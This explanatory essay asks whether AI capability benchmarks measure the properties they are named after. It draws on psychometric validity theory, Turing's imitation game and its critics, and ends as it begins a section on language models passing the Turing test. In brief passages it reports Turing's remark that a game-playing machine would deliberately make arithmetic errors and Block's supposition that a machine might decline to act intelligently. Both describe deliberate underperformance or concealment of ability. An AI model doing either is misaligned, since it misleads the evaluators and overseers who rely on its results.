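# Whether capability benchmarks measure the properties they name

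## What it takes for a test to measure a property

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Many well-known benchmarks are named after a property. For example, a set of school word problems serves as a test of mathematical reasoning, and a set of abstract puzzles as a test of general intelligence. The names matter because people act on them. Companies quote the scores when they release a model, journalists and regulators repeat them, and several AI developers have safety frameworks that call for stronger safeguards once a model passes some capability threshold. A good score might show that a system has the named property, or only that it does well on a stand-in. Psychologists argued over this measurement question in tests of people for decades before language models existed, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from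 them.

Each task or question in a benchmark is an item, and the score is usually the share of items that the system gets right. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric, and illustrates the division with GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write a short answer to a word problem, and the metric is an exact match between that answer and the stored one. Because the metric checks only the final answer, a model that remembers the answer gets the same mark as one that works it out.

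Language models train on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet. That text may include test items or their answers, which is called contamination, and a model can then answer by remembering them. The score also depends on the harness, the software around a model during a test, which includes the prompts, tools, memory and rules about retries. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. These problems matter because users and policymakers have little interest in any particular mathematics benchmark, as Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. They want to know whether the system can do mathematics, since that determines whether it can file taxes or price insurance.

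### What it is to have a capability

"Can do mathematics" needs its own definition. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) takes one from the philosophy of human abilities, where a long tradition holds that a person is able to do something if she would do it if she tried. On the paper's conditional analysis, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across a range of suitable items when it tries. A model tries to add when adding is a better explanation of its output than guessing, copying, reciting or anything else. This definition doesn't assume that the model has a will or a mind.

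In their toy case, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever comes next, then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it has not added anything. If a tester changes 23 to 24, this model will still answer 57, whereas a model that adds would answer 58. In a variant, the user tells the model to output a random number between 50 and 60 before giving the same sum, and the model happens to produce 57. The tester then replaces the plus sign with the word "plus". A model that adds will repeat its answer, while a model that picks at random probably will not. In general, if a model is doing the task, its output should change when something relevant to the task changes and stay the same when something irrelevant changes.

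A single success is weak evidence of an ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict may be luck. Even if he gets many right, he may have seen the same vases before with their labels on, or he may be sorting by wear when the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. They cite a real example from 2019, in which McCoy and colleagues examined BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Three shallow rules largely explained its success, including one that accepted any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT's performance dropped on items designed so that those rules gave the wrong answer.

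A single failure is even weaker evidence. Kevin may be distracted, or the light may be bad. The definition requires only that the model reliably succeed under *some* set of conditions, so a tester who reports a failure has ruled out only the harnesses they tried. Testers therefore work to bring out a model's best performance, which they call elicitation. Showing that a model *cannot* do something dangerous is harder than showing that it can, because no finite list of failed set-ups quite rules out another that would work, and one is enough to establish the capability.

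The analysis has limits, most of which its proposers concede. A behavioural test cannot distinguish two capabilities that produce the same behaviour in every condition. They give "genuine" understanding of language and sensitivity to which words occur together as a plausible example. For some tasks, such as translation, it is hard to change the wording without changing the task. More important for benchmarks, the definition depends on first choosing which items are suitable and what counts as success. A model may try to solve those items and reliably succeed even if they have little to do with the property the benchmark is named after.

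### Definitions that cannot fail and constructs that can

One way to close that gap is to define it out of existence. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in 1927 that a scientific concept means nothing more than the operations by which one measures it. Length, on this view, is what one gets by laying down a measuring rod in a prescribed way. A clumsy observer can still misread the rod, but the procedure cannot turn out to measure the wrong thing, because there is no further thing for it to miss. The psychologist Edwin Boring had taken a similar line on intelligence in 1923, when he identified it with whatever the tests of it measure. (Whether Alan Turing's imitation game, his 1950 replacement for the question "Can machines think?", works as a definition of this kind is a matter of dispute.)

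Defining a property by the test used to measure it guarantees that the test measures that property, but it also limits the property to that test. Bridgman accepted that measuring length with rods and then with light signals gives, strictly speaking, two concepts. Similarly, "reasoning as defined by GSM8K" has no bearing on any other set of problems until somebody checks that set too. People who announce that a model can reason mean more than that it can solve the problems in one benchmark.

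A property can be treated as a construct, an attribute that people postulate to explain test performance and cannot observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the classic statement of this idea, says that construct validation is involved whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of an attribute "which is not 'operationally defined.'" For example, an experimenter could define an animal's hunger as the number of hours since it last ate. But if she means a need in the animal's tissues, she will not equate hunger with elapsed time, because the animal's need also depends on how much energy it has burned. Elapsed time could then be an inaccurate measure of hunger. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct, and the term is useful only when the score could fail to measure that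 construct.

In a second example from the same paper, a questionnaire correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1. At 1 the two measures rise and fall together exactly, and at 0 neither helps predict the other in a straight-line prediction.) To use the questionnaire to predict sweating, its designer only needs to report that figure and describe the sample. But a designer who claims that it measures proneness to anxiety must also address rival explanations, such as the possibility that it measures academic ambition. Likewise, a benchmark designer needs little defence for saying that a model answered 90% of the questions, but has to address rival explanations when claiming that the model reasons.

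Cronbach and Meehl use the history of the thermometer to explain how a test can be checked against a property that nobody can observe. People began with the crude criterion that some objects feel hotter than others. Although a column of mercury does not look like a measure of hotness, its readings roughly agreed with touch, different observers got the same readings, and the melting point of a given material was nearly the same from sample to sample. Eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands, and by then people trusted the thermometer more than touch. A benchmark might be validated in the same way, starting from human impressions of which models are clever. But there still seems to be no accepted theory of why more reasoning in a language model should produce more right answers on that benchmark's particular items.

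### The evidence for a name, and two ways it fails

Without such a theory, test designers rely on several kinds of evidence. Content evidence concerns whether the test's items fairly sample what the construct covers. Bean and colleagues point to benchmarks that reuse questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a score on those questions is a poor guide to calculation with awkward numbers. Criterion evidence concerns whether scores predict an outcome outside the test that the construct should produce, as when an employer uses a block-stacking test to predict performance in a job that involves no blocks.

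Convergent evidence is agreement between different tests of the same construct. Discriminant evidence shows that tests of the same construct agree more than tests of different constructs do. In the anxiety example, Cronbach and Meehl suppose that the questionnaire correlates at .68 with an established anxiety scale and at .45 with other students' ratings of how tense a person is, which is convergent evidence. They also suppose that the questionnaire has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes it fairly safe to drop the rival interpretation that it measures academic ambition.

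Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes two ways a test can fail to measure a construct. Under-representation means that the test leaves out part of the construct. Irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. It can lower scores, as when a history exam in dense prose is needlessly hard for poor readers who know their history, or raise them, as when a musician has already practised the piece used in a sight-reading test. Contamination can likewise raise a model's benchmark score, because the model has seen test items in training, while a benchmark that accepts answers only in a fussy machine-readable format can penalise models that know the answer. The same test can both under-represent a construct and introduce irrelevant variance.

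Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on the property the test names. Messick notes that skill at communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers set as a goal. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives a similar case for AI. An engineer may want to measure a model's mathematical ability in order to predict its accuracy in one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thought. Both could use the same benchmark and the same name for what it measures, but they would need different evidence.

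Repeating a test does not remove irrelevant variance. In the oldest statistical account of testing, classical test theory, an observed score is the true score plus an error that averages out to zero:

observed score = true score + error

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that nearly all AI evaluations take this model for granted when they report average accuracy, and that AI systems break its assumptions. A model's answers shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, with settings such as how much randomness goes into choosing each word, and with the surrounding context. A more honest equation has extra terms:

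observed score = true score + effect of phrasing + effect of settings + effect of context + error

Repeating a test reduces only random error. A laboratory can run a benchmark a thousand times with the same prompt wording and the same harness, and get a very precise score that is still too high or too low.

Even averaging a model's results across test items assumes something about what capability is. Jo and Wilson contrast averaging with item response theory, the method behind many adaptive exams, which treats ability as a hidden quantity and estimates it from which items a test-taker gets right. Under that method, two models with the same percentage correct can receive different ability estimates, because some items separate strong test-takers from weak ones better than others do.

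### A worked example

A numerical example with invented figures makes convergent and discriminant evidence easier to see. Suppose a laboratory tests 200 language models on arithmetic and reading, each once by multiple choice and once by written answer. It then computes the correlation between each pair of the four tests across the models. Bold type marks the pairs that share a skill but differ in format.

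**Invented table 1: the skill dominates**

| | Arithmetic, multiple choice | Reading, multiple choice | Arithmetic, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, multiple choice | .40 | | |
| Arithmetic, written | **.75** | .30 | |
| Reading, written | .30 | **.70** | .35 |

**Invented table 2: the format dominates**

| | Arithmetic, multiple choice | Reading, multiple choice | Arithmetic, written |
|---|---|---|---|
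| Reading, multiple choice | .80 | | |
| Arithmetic, written | **.35** | .25 | |
| Reading, written | .25 | **.30** | .75 |

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) set four conditions for a table of this kind. First, the bold figures should be clearly above zero and large enough to justify further study. Second, they should exceed the correlations between tests that share neither skill nor format. Third, they should exceed the correlations between different skills tested in the same format. Fourth, the pattern of relations among the skills should be similar whichever formats are compared. The fourth condition is not really informative here because it needs at least three skills, and this table has only two, which gives a single relation.

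Table 1 meets the conditions. The two arithmetic tests correlate at .75 despite their different formats, while arithmetic and reading correlate at only .40 when they share a format and .30 when they do not. Table 2 meets the first two conditions, since .35 and .30 are above zero (comfortably so with 200 models) and above .25. It clearly fails the third, because a model's result on multiple-choice arithmetic predicts its result on multiple-choice *reading* (.80) far better than it predicts its result on written arithmetic (.35). Most of the variation between models comes from how they handle a format. Some may be good at spotting the odd option out, and others may lose marks on written answers by rambling.

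A laboratory that ran only the two multiple-choice tests would see only the .80 correlation, and might well conclude that a general ability underlies arithmetic and reading. Psychologists have come close to this error with real data. Campbell and Fiske reprint a study in which attitudes toward one's father and toward one's boss correlated at .64 in interviews, which looks like a general attitude to authority. But the interview measure of attitude toward the boss correlated at −.10 with a trait checklist measuring the same attitude. In another study, of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

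The case most similar to AI benchmarks is probably the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at .30, .23 and .31, and with subtests of similar form from a test of ordinary mental alertness at .31, .48 and .47. On these figures, the test did not measure a social intelligence separate from mental alertness.

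However, passing is weaker evidence than failing. If both arithmetic tests in table 1 drew on problems that circulate widely online, the models that had memorised the most would do well on both, and the .75 would reflect memory. Agreement between tests is evidence only to the extent that they don't share a weakness. The table also describes differences among 200 models, so it doesn't show whether any particular model can add.

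### Whether the property has to exist

So far "valid" has meant something like "well supported by evidence". Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think this confuses what validity is with how people find out about it. In their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. Correlations may be evidence that these conditions hold, but validity does not consist in them. McCullough (2017), in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, applies the conditions to three kinds of case. Some instruments clearly meet both. For others, the trait surely exists, but it is uncertain whether it affects the results. If the trait does not exist, no instrument can measure it.

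Messick holds that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. In his view, validity comes in degrees and extends to the consequences of using the scores. Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, turned this into a procedure with the argument-based approach he developed from the 1990s on. Whoever interprets a score should write out the steps from the answers to the conclusion, then defend each one. A typical chain runs from answers to a score, from the score on these items to the expected score on all items like them, and from there to performance outside the test. If a step fails, the conclusions after it lose their support, but the earlier ones are unaffected.

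The two accounts treat a name like "reasoning" differently. Suppose that what people call reasoning in a language model is a loose mix of recalling solution templates, doing arithmetic and keeping track of intermediate results. Then, for Borsboom and colleagues, there may be no single attribute that causes the scores, in which case no benchmark is a valid test of reasoning, however well its scores predict useful work. A benchmark could still be a valid test of one of the components. On Messick and Kane's view, the same benchmark might support a modest interpretation ("solves unfamiliar word problems of this type") but not a broader one ("reasons"), and its designers could keep using it under the modest interpretation.

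Kane's approach seems more workable for AI benchmarks because it does not require anyone to settle first whether reasoning is one thing. However, it allows a designer to defend a modest claim in the body of a paper while keeping the grand name in the title and press release. The causal condition is a good guard against that, even for people who reject it as a definition. To meet it, the designer must say what in the model makes scores go up and look for cases where the score would rise without it. The changes of wording and numbers that Harding and Sharadin recommend are an easy way to begin looking.

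Both accounts lead to the same four questions about any benchmark that bears the name of a property:

1. What property does the name refer to, and does anyone define it apart from the test?
2. What does the scoring rule record?
3. What links the two: a fair sample of items, agreement with different tests, success at predicting something outside the test, or a theory of why the property should raise the score?
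4. What else could explain the score, such as contamination, the format, the harness or a shortcut through the items?

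## Turing's replacement for "Can machines think?"

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Alan Turing declined to define thinking and instead replaced the question with one about a guessing game, which became the best-known test of a machine for a mental property. Philosophers still disagree about what kind of replacement this was, and what the game measures depends on the answer.

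### Why he would not define his terms by common usage

A paper on whether machines can think would normally begin by defining "machine" and "think" according to how people use the words. Turing thought this dangerous. If common usage fixes the meaning of "think", he argued, then we should find out whether machines think by running something like a Gallup poll, which is absurd. He doesn't explain why it is absurd, but later remarks in the paper suggest a reason. A poll in 1950 would have recorded opinions that people had formed from machines with tiny memories and one narrow job each. Turing believed that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted." A definition based on usage could therefore give the answer no in 1950 and yes in 2000 for the same machine.

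Turing defined "machine" but used the imitation game in place of a definition of "think." For "machine," he wanted to permit every engineering technique, including ones whose makers could not explain how the result worked, and to exclude people born in the usual way. These wishes conflict, since biologists might one day grow a person from a single cell, and nobody would call that building a thinking machine. He therefore admitted only digital computers. He argued that this restriction is not severe, because a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states.

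### How the game runs

Turing first describes a game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to say which is the man. The interrogator types questions and reads typed answers. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, so if asked about his hair, he may describe long strands in a woman's style. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can type the same thing. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing replaces "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as in the game between the man and the woman.

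Turing restates the question more than once. He later asks whether there are *imaginable* digital computers that would do well, a question that no trial of the computers of 1950 could have settled. Finally he asks whether one particular computer, with adequate storage, speed and programming, could play its part satisfactorily against a man. Some commentators have inferred from the first wording that the machine has to pass for a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland (2004), in his introduction to the paper in *The Essential Turing*, thinks this unlikely, because Turing's later descriptions have the machine imitating a man or a human brain. In Copeland's view, the game between the man and the woman supplies the score the machine has to match.

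Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers, with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The machine would therefore fool the interrogator in at least 30 per cent of games. Turing offered this figure as a prediction, though people often quote it as the pass mark. If, to use invented figures, men fooled interrogators in 40 per cent of games and a machine fooled them in 30 per cent, the forecast would be correct, but the machine would still fall short of the standard in the original question, which is to fool interrogators as often as a man does.

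The typed messages separate intellectual capacities from physical ones, so that a machine doesn't lose for lacking human skin, and they let the interrogator raise almost any subject. In Turing's specimen answers, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a small chess problem and, after a pause of about 30 seconds, adds 34957 to 70764 and gets 105621 instead of 105721. Whether or not Turing planted that error, he says later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

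The game measures how often interrogators choose wrongly, and a machine can improve its score by getting sums wrong. If the property of interest is thought in general, the machine's skill at hiding its arithmetic ability adds what test designers call irrelevant variance. That skill would be relevant only if "thinking" meant thinking as people do.

### The argument from consciousness

One of the nine objections Turing answers in the paper directly concerns whether the test is valid. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it.

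Turing first replies that if this demand is right, and the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. Nobody follows this rule in practice, and people instead keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks."

Turing adds that examiners already use a version of the game in oral examinations, to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it like a parrot. He imagines a machine being examined on a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner says that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a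 typical winter's day, not a special one. Jefferson had called artificial signals of feeling "an easy contrivance", which Turing takes to mean something like a recording of a sonnet with a switch to turn it on. Turing doubts that Jefferson would say the same of a machine that could keep up answers of this quality.

The comparison with an oral examination is good because each question can depend on the last answer, so scripted answers soon fail. The appeal to politeness seems weaker. People credit one another with thought partly because of what they say, but also because they have similar bodies and histories, and a machine can match only the conversation. Turing grants that consciousness is somewhat mysterious, but denies that anyone has to solve the mystery before answering his question.

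### Three readings of the replacement

Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". The philosopher James Moor (1976) objected that if the old question is meaningless, nobody can judge whether the new one is a suitable replacement. Shieber (2007) gives an example in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. Someone might propose replacing "Can machines think?" with "Can machines calculate square roots to any desired precision?" Anyone could fairly object that this is useless as a replacement, but to do so they must have some idea of what thinking is. Turing partly concedes the point when he says that he cannot altogether abandon the original question, since people will disagree about whether the substitution is appropriate. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said that his question was not the same as whether machines think, but seemed near enough for the purpose.

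Suppose a machine fools interrogators as often as men do over a hundred games, and its engineers then open it to see how it works. Commentators would treat the engineers' findings differently depending on how they read Turing.

Some take the game to be an operational definition, like Bridgman's definition of length. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges and the cognitive scientist Robert French both use that term. The philosopher Ned Block writes that Turing wanted to define intelligence in a way that applied to men and machines alike. On this reading, a machine that succeeds in the game thinks, whatever engineers discover about it, because thinking is nothing more than success in the game. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block's 1981 paper, objects that this makes the test infallible, so that it would be absurd to ask whether a machine had failed for some extraneous reason.

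Copeland rejects this reading and holds that Turing offered a criterion. On his account, success in the game is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary, just as breathing unaided is sufficient for being alive but some living people cannot do it. The texts support him. Turing uses the word "criterion" in 1950, and in 1952 he says that he does not want to define thinking. In the 1950 paper he also suggests that a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a man does. Such a machine would think but fail the game, which is impossible if thinking *is* success in the game. Turing calls this objection very strong, and answers only that it need not trouble anyone if some machine does play well.

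If the game is a criterion, the machine with a hundred successes thinks, and a machine that fails may or may not think. Unlike a definition, a criterion can be mistaken, and the engineers would refute this one if they looked inside the machine and found that it plainly did not think. Anyone who relies on the criterion therefore needs some reason to believe that only thinking things pass. In his paper, Turing offers little beyond the comparison with oral examinations, and he says he has no very convincing positive arguments.

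Moor makes the more modest proposal that the game is "a source of good inductive evidence" that a machine thinks, evidence that later discoveries can outweigh. Shieber points out that this involves two steps. An observer first infers from a sample of good conversations that the machine can converse well in general, and then infers that it thinks, because thinking best explains that ability. The philosopher Douglas Stalker replied to Moor in 1978 that a better explanation was that the machine was following a particular computational procedure. Moor answered that thinking was at least as good an explanation. On his view, the hundred successes make it likely that the machine thinks, and the engineers' report could make it more or less likely.

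Moor's reading is the closest to how test designers treat a construct, and it seems the most useful of the three because it makes people look for rival explanations for a machine's success, such as preparation. *The flawed Turing test*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical AI that passes the test even though it was built to track rats across a city. Its success would be impressive evidence of general intelligence. But nearly everyone has heard of the test, and the first machines to pass will probably be built to do so, so their success will be weaker evidence of other abilities.

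### Block's lookup machine

Block, and John Searle in his Chinese room argument, describe things that would pass the test without thinking, and so deny that passing is *sufficient* for thought. French makes a separate objection, that passing isn't *necessary* because some things might think and still fail.

Shieber uses two comparisons to explain why people disagree about whether passing Turing's test is sufficient for intelligence. A schoolboy can fake a cold by coughing, because a cold is a hidden germ and coughing is only its symptom. But nobody can fake fluency in Italian through an hour of perfect Italian conversation, because fluency consists in talking like that. People who think the test is sufficient regard intelligence as something like fluency, while those who disagree regard it as something like the germ.

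Block sets out to show that intelligence has a hidden part. English has a finite number of words, so there is a finite number of conversations that two people could type in an hour. Imagine that a very large team with a very large grant writes out all those in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by deciding in each case what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A simple machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and types the fourth. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a machine of this kind in 1956. Block's argument runs as follows:

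1. A machine that looks up a stored reply to anything an interrogator might type in an hour is possible.
2. This machine would pass a test that lasts an hour.
3. The machine is not intelligent.
4. Therefore, passing the test is not sufficient for intelligence.

The claim that the machine would pass is fairly safe, since its makers fill the list with passing answers. An interrogator might ask about this morning's news. Block replies that the machine could play someone like Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years, and that not knowing current events isn't a sign of stupidity. A critic could also insist on a test of unlimited length, but people would die before finishing it, so they would fail too.

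The claim that the lookup machine is not intelligent has strong intuitive support. Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly in both games, but anyone who learns his method stops thinking he is a genius. If engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, Block would credit the machine with the results, rather than its makers. The lookup machine is different because somebody on the programming team literally thought of each of its jokes. Block also accepts that Martians with psychological mechanisms very different from ours could be intelligent, as long as they didn't work like the lookup machine.

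Some philosophers have still resisted Block's argument. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, argues that nobody may fill the table by having sentient beings act out a response to every possible input. This would rule out the obvious way of writing Aunt Bertha's lines. The demand is reasonable, because otherwise an enormous amount of thinking goes into the machine before the test begins. Still, it is hard to believe that a device is thinking when all it does is match strings.

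The remaining claim is that the machine is possible. Block considers the objection that it would be too large to exist. Suppose there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's test takes 100 of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his argument requires only *logical* possibility. If "intelligent" meant "able to converse sensibly", an unintelligent thing that converses sensibly would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, but the lookup machine involves no contradiction, however large it is.

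Block's lookup-table machine refutes Turing's game as a definition of thinking but, as Copeland points out, not as a criterion. A criterion only has to hold in the actual world, and Block's machine shows that it fails in some imaginary world with room for the table. A merely conceivable explanation is even less of a problem for someone who uses the game as evidence of thinking. They need to consider whether a machine that passes in the actual world might really be working from a table.

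### The arithmetic of the table

Shieber accepts that a lookup machine is logically possible and calculates whether one could physically exist. He begins with the predictability of English. If each character were an even choice among 26 letters and a space, it would carry about 4.75 bits of information. But anyone who has read the first part of an English sentence can often guess the next letter, and estimates put the real figure at about one bit per character. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Each extra character therefore doubles the number of texts that the table has to cover:

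texts of *n* characters ≈ 2ⁿ

For 500 characters of questioning, about 100 words, this gives

2⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

Even if each stored reply took up only one bit, the table would need about 10¹⁵⁰ bits. According to work in quantum gravity, the surface area of a region of space limits how much information it can hold, so the accessible universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits. The table would need about 10³⁰ times that capacity.

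On this estimate, the universe could hold a table for about 400 characters, since 2⁴⁰⁰ is roughly 10¹²⁰. Shieber also gives a cruder estimate that packs information throughout the volume of the universe and, after generous rounding, allows 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table for 500 characters would fit within that limit, but one for 670 would not, and 670 characters take less than a minute to say at a normal speaking rate. Because each character doubles the size of the table, mistakes about physics make little difference. Even a universe that held 10¹²⁰⁰ bits would be full after about 4,000 characters, or four minutes of speech, which is less than the five minutes in Turing's forecast.

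A memorizing machine also has to retrieve its reply before the interrogator notices a delay, and no signal can cross its storage faster than light. Shieber (2014) accounts for this limit in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, and also considers smaller devices. A store with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre could cover less than six seconds of conversation.

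The calculation shows that no machine has a reply to everything. To conclude that a particular machine which passed was not using a table, one also has to rule out luck in the choice of questions, and for this Shieber uses a sampling argument. Suppose that a machine can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning, and that an interrogator picks *k* of them at random. The chance that it responds sensibly to more than three-quarters of those is below

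e^(−*k*/16).

The limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 lines of questioning and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A table that covered only one in 10³⁰ lines of questioning would fail almost at once.

The weak point is the phrase "at random". Real interrogators ask predictable questions, such as where the witness grew up and what the weather is like, and a table that only had to answer these could be far smaller. Shieber notes that if an interrogator keeps to subjects that a machine's makers have prepared it for, the transcript will impress onlookers without proving anything. He also notes that the storage needed for a *fixed* set of questions grows only in proportion to its length. His reply therefore doesn't apply to most benchmarks, because a table for a thousand published questions needs only a thousand rows, which a phone could easily store.

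It also doesn't follow that a machine that passes must think. Shieber says he has answered only Block's argument, not every possible one, and many kinds of machine fall between a pure lookup table and a mind. Block describes a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, ELIZA would pick out the word "father" and respond with a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. McDermott would not accept a vaguely imagined set of tricks as a substitute for the full table in a philosophical argument, and he seems right. But the hybrid is a more serious problem for actual tests than the table is, because people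 can build one, and how well it does depends on how gullible the interrogators are.

### The Chinese room

John Searle's argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) applies to every possible program, not only to lookup tables. He imagines himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing, and he passes other slips out by following the rules, which refer to the symbols only by their shapes. The rules are so good that Chinese speakers outside take the answers for a native speaker's, but Searle still doesn't understand a word. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, he concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. A computer could therefore pass Turing's game in Chinese without understanding Chinese.

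The best-known reply to Searle is that he looks for understanding in the wrong part of the system. In the room he does the job of a processor, and nobody claims that a computer's processor understands Chinese by itself. Any understanding would belong to the whole system of man, rulebook, symbols and notes. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

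Searle's answer to the systems reply is less decisive than it looks. If someone asked the man in English whether he understood Chinese, he would say no, but if they asked in Chinese, the answer would be a fluent yes. Searle counts the English answer as the true one, but the two sides disagree about whether it describes everything going on in the man's head. A defender of the systems reply can say that the head now runs two systems, only one of which knows Chinese. Searle's answer assumes that rules about the shapes of symbols can never by themselves give the symbols meaning. Shieber considers that premise an article of faith, "too woolly to argue against". This is harsh, since many people find the premise obvious, but the story of the room illustrates it and does little to prove it.

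Block describes a mechanism that could produce a good score without thought, and a tester can look for it or design questions that defeat it. Searle's objection, by contrast, applies equally to every program, however it works and whatever it scores. If he is right, no conversation could show that a program understands, but his argument gives no reason to trust one program's score less than another's.

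### French's questions about human experience

The simplest reason to deny that intelligence requires passing the test is that an intelligent machine might be unwilling to pass. Block notes that such a machine's program might make it believe that acting intelligently is not in its interest. He therefore defines conversational intelligence as a *capacity* to respond sensibly, which a machine can have without using it. Some philosophers likewise define a model's capability by what the model would do if it tried.

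That repair does not answer the objection in French's 1990 paper, *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*. French argues that a machine could be as intelligent as anyone, try its best, and still lose. He compares the game to a test for flight invented on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The islanders' philosophers decide that a thing flies if nobody watching it on a radar screen can tell it from a seagull. Anything that passes probably does fly, but aeroplanes, helicopters and bats all fail.

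In the imitation game, the equivalent of the radar screen is a set of questions about what French calls subcognition, the unconscious associations people form by living in human bodies and cultures. An interrogator might ask the witnesses to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear and as the surname of a glamorous film star. People's ratings tend to agree, even though few have considered these questions before, because the invented words call up real ones such as "ugly" and "blob". French has the interrogator survey a sample of people beforehand and then see which witness comes closer to their average. He also proposes measuring how quickly the witnesses recognise words. People recognise "butter" slightly faster when they have just seen "bread", and a machine would have to reproduce many such small differences. He concludes that only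 something that had experienced the world as people do could pass against a well-prepared interrogator, which makes the game a test of human intelligence, and of human experience in particular.

This is a convincing argument against necessity, and Shieber regards the general point as uncontroversial. The further claim that no machine without a human life could *ever* pass is more doubtful, because people's associations leave traces in what they write, and a machine might learn many of them from text. Whether it would learn enough is an empirical question, and researchers have since tested language models on versions of the game.

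The game's defenders could forbid questions like French's, but he argues that no clear line separates them from ordinary ones, since associations affect nearly everything people say. They could instead have the judges decide whether the answers are intelligent rather than which witness is human. A machine could then rate "Flugblogs" a splendid name for a cereal without being penalized, as long as it could explain why. Block objects that this makes the test circular as a definition of intelligence, because the judges have to decide what counts as intelligent before they can score the answers. Judges may also mark down a machine because its style of thinking seems mechanical to them.

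## What language models showed by passing the imitation game

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, reported two experiments in which people who chatted with a language model and a person side by side usually took the model for the person. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 and adds a third experiment with longer conversations. The researchers recorded what interrogators asked and why they decided as they did, so the experiments also give evidence about what the imitation game measures.

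### The five-minute games

The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and, in a separate experiment, 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator typed to two witnesses on a split screen, knowing that one was a person and the other a machine, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes, with about eight messages in each conversation, so an interrogator typically sent each witness only about four.

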